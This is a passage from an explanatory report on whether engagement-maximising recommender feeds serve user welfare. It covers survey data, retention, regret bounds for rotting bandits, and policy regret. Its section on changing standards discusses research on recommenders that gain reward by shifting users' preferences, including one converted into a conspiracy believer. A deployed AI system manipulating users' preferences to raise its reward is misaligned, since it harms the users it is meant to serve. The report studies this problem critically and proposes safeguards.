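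Li and colleagues train a separate part of the model on these answers, because the much larger volume of clicks and viewing times would outweigh them in the ordinary training data. They prevent the behavioural data from changing this part, and add a training objective that pushes the main ranking towards the order this part predicts. When the app is running, only the main ranking determines what users see.

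In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one part of the app and 0.53% in another, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time also rose, by 0.56% and 0.46%. The platform could therefore improve reported satisfaction somewhat without losing engagement. A week is too short to show whether users would tire of the new feed more slowly.

The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 80% of viewers are satisfied, but only 1% of them answer, compared with 3% of the dissatisfied. Measured satisfaction would then be 57%. Kuaishou's question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so viewers who are bored with a topic and skip all its videos immediately are never asked about them.

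Li and colleagues defend their survey by showing that viewers who say they are satisfied also engage more with the video than they usually do, and dissatisfied viewers engage less. This suggests that viewers don't answer carelessly, but it can't show that the survey corrects the errors in engagement, because the survey is being checked against engagement. The answers also reflect momentary enjoyment rather than considered preference.

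A platform could learn more by asking users about whole sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length. In the earlier example with $p=0.8$, average utility is 2.2 for sessions of two items, 0.9 for sessions of six and −4.1 for sessions of twelve. If surveys showed satisfaction falling in this way, the platform would have good reason to think its content was valuable at first and then hard to stop consuming.

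In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a later method from Kuaishou that tries to infer satisfaction from behaviour alone. They assume that the platform never observes satisfaction directly, and that clicks, viewing time and likes are partial signs of it that often conflict. People might watch one video for a long time but rarely like it, and watch another only briefly but like it often. The model predicts a score and an uncertainty for each video, and training gives more weight to pairs of videos on which the signals disagree. They report that this brings the ranking closer to users' questionnaire answers. But a conflict between viewing time and likes doesn't show which of them is right, so checking the method's results still requires questionnaires.

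### Why tired users might keep platforms honest

Despite these problems, there is a good case for using engagement to measure what users want. Watching one more video at midnight may be an impulse, but returning for months requires many separate decisions, some of them made away from the app. In the two-system model, the reflective system decides whether to open the app. If a feed bores people or leaves them worse off, they can stop using it, and the company loses the advertising revenue that depends on their attention. Retention, the rate at which users keep coming back, should therefore reflect their considered preferences better than clicks do.

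Experiments support part of this argument. Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. These comparisons test the companies' full ranking systems, which also use quality scores and other adjustments, so the differences can't be attributed to predicted engagement alone.

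Caring about retention also gives platforms a reason to resist clickbait. In 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by viewing time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. When YouTube later demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a group without the change. Concern for retention alone would have justified both changes.

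The alternatives to engagement also have serious weaknesses. Survey answers are scarce, and people may say what they think they ought to say, so economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements. For much ordinary content, engagement may be a reasonable guide. Even in the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, and at Kuaishou satisfaction and watch time rose together.

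How well retention protects users depends partly on how long a company is willing to wait. Facebook removed some of its quality adjustments for a random group of users, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages built to carry advertising. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so a platform could easily adopt a feed that tires people out, because none of them would have left yet.

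Retention is also a poor measure of how much the remaining users benefit. In the two-system example, suppose that the time spent on one item would be worth 0.5 elsewhere to half the users and 1.5 to the other half, and that moreishness rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The second group all quit, while the first group's sessions double from three items to six, so total viewing is unchanged. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching for this kind of fall in user numbers as a warning sign. But the users who stay are also worse off, because their utility falls from 4.5 to 3. If the platform had only users like them, retention would stay the same even though every user was worse off.

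## Does low regret imply low welfare loss?

Suppose a platform runs FEWA or RAW-UCB for so long that its average regret per showing is close to zero. A defender of the feed could argue that users have lost almost nothing: the algorithm collected nearly as much reward as the best possible sequence of showings, so each user had nearly the best possible experience. This argument needs five premises:

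1. The recorded reward measures the user's welfare.
2. An arm loses value only when the feed shows it, and never regains it.
3. The best sequence of showings is the right standard of comparison.
4. The user has nothing better to do than keep watching.
5. The standard for judging the user's welfare stays the same throughout.

The proofs of the regret bounds assume rested decay but don't establish it, and they have no bearing on the other four premises.

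### When the guarantee carries over

Reward doesn't have to equal welfare for the argument to work. Suppose the welfare from a showing depends only on its expected reward, through an increasing function $g$ that is the same for every arm. Suppose also that the slope of $g$ is at most $M$, so one extra unit of reward adds at most $M$ units of welfare. If the arms are rested and rotting, then

$$\text{welfare regret}\;\le\;M\times\text{engagement regret}.$$

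This result and its proof were derived for this report. The proof starts from Seznec and colleagues' formula for regret, which is the value of the pulls the algorithm missed minus the value of the pulls it made in excess. Pulls shared by the algorithm's sequence and the best plan cancel out.

1. *Missed and excess pulls are equal in number.* The algorithm and the best plan both make $T$ pulls, so each missed pull can be paired with an excess pull.

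2. *In each pair, the missed pull is worth at least as much.* The best plan collects the $T$ highest values on all the lists. A missed pull has one of those values, $x$, and an excess pull has a value $y$ from outside them, so $x\ge y$.

3. *The welfare gap in each pair is limited.* Since the slope of $g$ is at most $M$, $g(x)-g(y)\le M(x-y)$.

4. *The pairs add up to the two regrets.* Summing over all pairs gives
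$$\sum_j\bigl[g(x_j)-g(y_j)\bigr]\;\le\;M\sum_j(x_j-y_j).$$
The sum on the right is the engagement regret. The sum on the left is the welfare regret, because $g$ preserves the order of the values and the plan with the $T$ highest rewards therefore also has the highest welfare.

The two arms from the earlier six-showing example illustrate the pairing. Arm A gives rewards of 10, 7, 4, 1, 1, 1 and arm B gives 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3. A feed that shows A five times and B once collects a total of 29 instead of the maximum 36. It collects two of A's 1s in place of B's 5 and 4, so its regret is $(5-1)+(4-1)=7$. If the welfare from each showing is the square root of its reward, the slope is at most 0.5 for rewards of 1 or more, so the result limits the welfare loss to $0.5 \times 7 = 3.5$. The actual loss is about 2.24.

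The inequality holds on every run, so it also holds on average. Multiplying any bound on expected engagement regret by $M$ therefore gives a bound on expected welfare regret.

The result also shows what happens if engagement is only an approximate guide. Suppose actual welfare can differ from $g$ by up to $\varepsilon$ on each showing. The best plan might then gain $\varepsilon$ on every showing while the algorithm loses $\varepsilon$ on every showing, so the bound becomes

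$$\text{welfare regret}\;\le\;M\times\text{engagement regret}+2\varepsilon T.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the user could lose 0.1 per showing however long the algorithm learns. A longer horizon reduces the average loss from learning but not from measuring the wrong thing.

### Level engagement and falling welfare

Now take two arms for which no such function exists. A viewer always has a 60% chance of finishing a video from arm A. Each of the first 100 views adds 0.5 to the viewer's welfare, but each later one subtracts 0.1, perhaps because they now watch out of habit. Arm B always has a 50% chance of being finished and adds 0.4 to welfare. Over 1,000 showings, possible feeds compare as follows:

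| Showings of A | Showings of B | Engagement | Engagement regret | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 0 | −40 |
| 500 | 500 | 550 | 50 | 210 |
| 100 | 900 | 510 | 90 | 410 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |

Always showing A has zero engagement regret but gives the viewer a welfare of −40. The best feed for the viewer has a welfare of 410, so always showing A has a welfare regret of 450. The feed with the highest possible engagement regret has a welfare within 10 points of the best feed's.

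Both arms are rested, and neither arm's engagement or welfare ever rises, so the failure comes entirely from using engagement as the reward. An engagement of 0.6 corresponds to a welfare of 0.5 early on and −0.1 later, so $g$ would have to take two different values at 0.6.

The welfare loss grows as the algorithm gets better at maximizing engagement. Each showing of B adds 0.1 to engagement regret, so an algorithm with engagement regret $R$ can have shown B at most $10R$ times. After the first 100 views of A, replacing a showing of A with one of B would raise welfare by 0.5. If average engagement regret tends to zero as the horizon grows, the average welfare loss therefore tends to 0.5 per showing.

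A similar loss can occur without decay. If viewers finish 60% of gossip videos and 50% of language lessons, but a gossip video adds 0.1 to welfare and a lesson adds 0.4, a feed that maximises engagement shows gossip videos instead of lessons and loses 0.3 of welfare on every showing.

Users might fix the problem themselves by refusing content they don't want to encourage. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective side decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. Suppose a tempting item holds the user for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. If the user always opens the rewarding items, they have to refuse more than 60% of the tempting ones before the algorithm gets more of their time by recommending rewarding items.

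A user who refuses a recommendation gives up whatever they would have enjoyed, and the benefit comes later. Shirali finds that this strategy benefits only users who look far enough ahead, while the algorithm effectively steers everyone else towards its own objective. A signal of disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce the foresight required. In the two-arm example, the viewer would need to skip a little more than one in six of the A videos they now finish. That seems manageable, but a habitual viewer may not notice that anything needs correcting.

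### Recovery and the right benchmark

The argument can also fail when reward measures welfare perfectly. In the rebounding example with a favourite topic and a filler topic, alternating the topics would earn more than the greedy policy. An analyst who treated the recorded values as rotting lists would still calculate zero regret for the greedy policy.

The analyst overlooks that the recorded values could have been different under another policy. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (Lindner, Heidari and Krause, 2021) distinguishes external regret from policy regret. External regret compares the algorithm with the best single arm, using the rewards that resulted from the algorithm's own choices. Policy regret, the measure used for rotting arms, accounts for how other choices would have changed later rewards.

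Clickbait illustrates the difference. Suppose a misleading video gets more engagement than a solid one but lowers the viewer's trust in whatever comes next:

| Previous video | Reward from clickbait now | Reward from a solid video now |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Clickbait | 0.3 | 0.1 |

After the first showing, a feed of nothing but clickbait earns 0.3 each time. Its external regret is zero, because a solid video would have earned only 0.1 from the same distrustful viewer. A feed of solid videos earns 0.8 each time but has an external regret of 0.2 per showing, because clickbait would have earned 1.0 from its trusting viewer. The clickbait feed therefore has lower external regret even though it earns less. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that this conflict is unavoidable in some problems, where any sequence of choices with low external regret has high policy regret,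 and vice versa.

The bounds for rotting arms limit policy regret, but they hold only when values never rise. Lindner and colleagues study arms whose value rises at first and may later fall. They simulate a recommender in which novelty temporarily raises engagement above the level the user's lasting preferences would support. An algorithm that accounted for this pattern did much better than a greedy one and several standard bandit algorithms over long horizons, but worse over short ones.

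Even when regret is measured against the best sequence, the benchmark is only what the platform could have done with its catalogue. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead defines regret as what a user lost by following a recommendation, and notes that few studies do this. The two measures can differ greatly when everything in the catalogue is bad for the user.

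### Regret is not a level of welfare

In the earlier three-topic feed, every topic is worthless after 140 showings in total. If the greedy feed continues to 1,000 showings, the viewer finishes about 36 videos, none of them among the last 860. The feed still has zero regret, because no other sequence could have done better.

In general, regret measures the gap between the best possible total reward and the algorithm's total, regardless of how high either is. Liu and colleagues point out that when a standard bandit has to pull an arm every round, rewards between −10 and 0 pose the same problem as rewards between 0 and 10, because subtracting 10 from every reward lowers both totals equally. A feed that leaves its users worse off can therefore have the same regret as one that leaves them better off.

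The theory behind FEWA even allows an arm's value to fall below zero without limit. Suppose the three topics start with welfare values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 per video, and each showing subtracts 0.01 from its topic's value with no floor. Suppose also that the algorithm observes welfare directly, so there is no measurement problem. Over 1,000 showings, the best sequence has a total welfare of about −1,193. An algorithm that matches it has zero regret even though it greatly harms the viewer.

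Adding "show nothing" as an arm changes this. If an empty slot is always worth 0, it is a valid rotting arm, since a rotting arm's value may stay constant. The greedy policy then shows about 140 videos and stops, for a total welfare of about 36.

With the extra arm, a regret bound also limits harm. Showing nothing throughout gives a total of 0, so the best plan is worth at least 0, and the user's expected welfare can't fall below zero by more than the regret bound. With ten topics, an eleventh arm for showing nothing, and welfare between −0.5 and 0.5 per showing, RAW-UCB's bound guarantees an average of at least −0.04 after a million showings. After 10,000 showings it guarantees only −0.34, which is little protection when the worst possible average is −0.5.

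This limit requires a reward with a meaningful zero, which a click count lacks. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the natural zero is the value of what the user would otherwise be doing. In the earlier two-arm example, if A were the only arm, the feed would stop after 100 videos with a total of 50 if the reward were welfare, but would never stop if the reward were engagement.

The value of doing something else also changes with time. Sleep may be worth more to a viewer at one in the morning than at nine in the evening, so an empty slot can become more valuable relative to a video during a session, which rotting models don't allow. Even if the value could only fall, the feed would mix rested and restless arms, and Seznec and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm can then incur regret proportional to the horizon.

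The rotting model also makes stopping permanent. Once every topic has negative value for a viewer, none can recover, so the feed should never show that viewer another video. If interest returns overnight, the feed should stop only until the next day. The case for letting a feed end is therefore stronger than the model's account of when it should restart.

Users can also close the app themselves, of course, but habit may keep them watching.

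### When exposure changes the standard

So far, each video has had one welfare value at the time of viewing. But exposure can change what a person cares about, so the same feed can be good by one standard and bad by another. Suppose a viewer starts the year valuing language lessons at 0.8 and gossip at 0.1. After 100 gossip videos and no lessons, they value gossip at 0.5 and lessons at 0.2. The feed's welfare regret is 70 by their original values and zero by their new ones.

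*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem with a user called Bob, who initially rates being shown conspiracy content at −100. After the first showing, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at +100. Ten showings earn a total of $-100+9\times100=800$ if each is scored by Bob's rating at the time, but −1,000 if all are scored by his original rating.

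Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use the judgement of the moment, because they add up engagement as it occurs. If changing a user leads to a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead can then have an incentive to change them. They compare this objective with seven others:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
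|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | The system can gain by making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Old preferences can become locked in |
| Natural shifts reward | The user's as it would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help the user improve on that development |
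| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with no influence on it allowed | The system may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The user's at the next step only | Clickbait can still pay |
| Privileged reward | One judgement chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the user could come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

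Using the initial judgement can also go badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write while he was miserable.

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every judgement the user could come to hold rates it at least as highly as leaving the user alone. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy improves on according to every judgement. Like the "show nothing" arm, it compares the system with having no system. For Bob, only inaction passes, because his original self objects to any conspiracy content. What inaction means for a feed is also unclear. It could be an empty screen, a chronological list of posts, or whatever the person would have watched elsewhere.

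A greedy bandit algorithm wouldn't plan to convert Bob, since the first conspiracy video brings a large immediate loss. But it has to try arms to learn about them, and showing him two conspiracy videos in a row could be enough to convert him. The second would yield +100, and the algorithm would then keep showing them. This rise in value violates the rotting assumption, so the regret bounds would no longer apply.

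The argument still holds after a change of standard if welfare increases with engagement under both the old standard and the new one. The same plan is then best under both, and the transfer result holds for each with its own value of $M$. For example, a viewer may care less about everything in March than in January but still rank the videos the same way. The difficult cases are those in which the viewer's ranking changes.

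*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes estimating how a recommender would change its users before its release, and penalising changes outside a range considered safe. In simulations, systems trained with the penalty stayed closer to that range. The method needs a model of how preferences produce choices, and nobody can check the inferred preferences directly. Somebody also has to decide which changes are safe, because the method doesn't determine that.

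### Running the algorithm on satisfaction ratings

In response to the problems with engagement, the platform could ask viewers how satisfied they were and use their answers as the reward for RAW-UCB instead of engagement. If satisfaction is the chosen standard of welfare and falls with repetition as the rotting model requires, the regret bound would apply directly to welfare.

Satisfaction can fall with every view, but the platform measures it on very few. Li and colleagues report a response rate on Kuaishou of under one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, there would be at least a 90% chance of getting no answers during the 1,000 showings in the two-arm example.

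Sparse ratings are less of a problem when values stay fixed. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) studies algorithms that observe a reward only when they query it. Until an algorithm has made enough queries, its regret grows in proportion to the number of showings. But if one arm is clearly best, the number of queries needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Once the algorithm has identified that arm, it rarely needs to query again.

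With rotting arms, old answers go out of date. Suppose an arm loses $d$ per showing and viewers rate a share $\rho$ of showings. An average of the latest $m$ ratings covers about $m/\rho$ showings, so its error is roughly

$$\underbrace{\frac{dm}{2\rho}}_{\text{out-of-date ratings}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}}_{\text{noise}} .$$

The best choice of $m$ gives an error of about $1.5\,\sigma^{2/3}(d/\rho)^{1/3}$. If users rate only one showing in 10,000, the error is therefore the same as if they rated every showing of an arm that decays 10,000 times faster.

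For example, suppose an arm starts at 0.6 and loses 0.001 per showing, with $\sigma=0.5$. If the viewer rated every video, the best window would contain about 63 ratings and have an error of about 0.09. With one rating per 10,000 showings, the platform has only about a 6% chance of receiving any rating in the 600 showings before the arm's value reaches zero. The platform could ask more often, but Merlis and colleagues note that repeated requests for feedback annoy people, so asking could lower the welfare it is meant to measure.

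Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one way to predict the missing answers. The system asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict these ratings, partly from the main ranking model's engagement predictions. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

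This is good evidence that survey answers can improve a feed, but a regret bound for predicted ratings would not account for errors in the predictions. In Meta's offline tests, when the model classed a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% with the earlier rules. These errors enter the $2\varepsilon T$ term, which doesn't shrink with learning. They could be largest when people watch out of habit. A model that relied only on engagement would give arm A the same score before and after the 100th view, because the viewer's engagement stays at 0.6.

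The survey's wording also affects the guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely choose anything below 4 on five-point scales, and that asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar. If a drop from 4.6 to 4.4 can represent a large loss of enjoyment, then $M$ is large, and low regret in ratings still allows a substantial loss of welfare.

Pooling answers across users could help if the platform recorded how many similar videos each person had already seen. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, so it could compare the ratings of people on their fifth cooking video with those of people on their fiftieth. If it assigned the number of earlier videos at random, the comparison would show how quickly satisfaction falls on average. A feed could then change topic before engagement dropped. The average would still not show which viewers tire unusually quickly or slowly.
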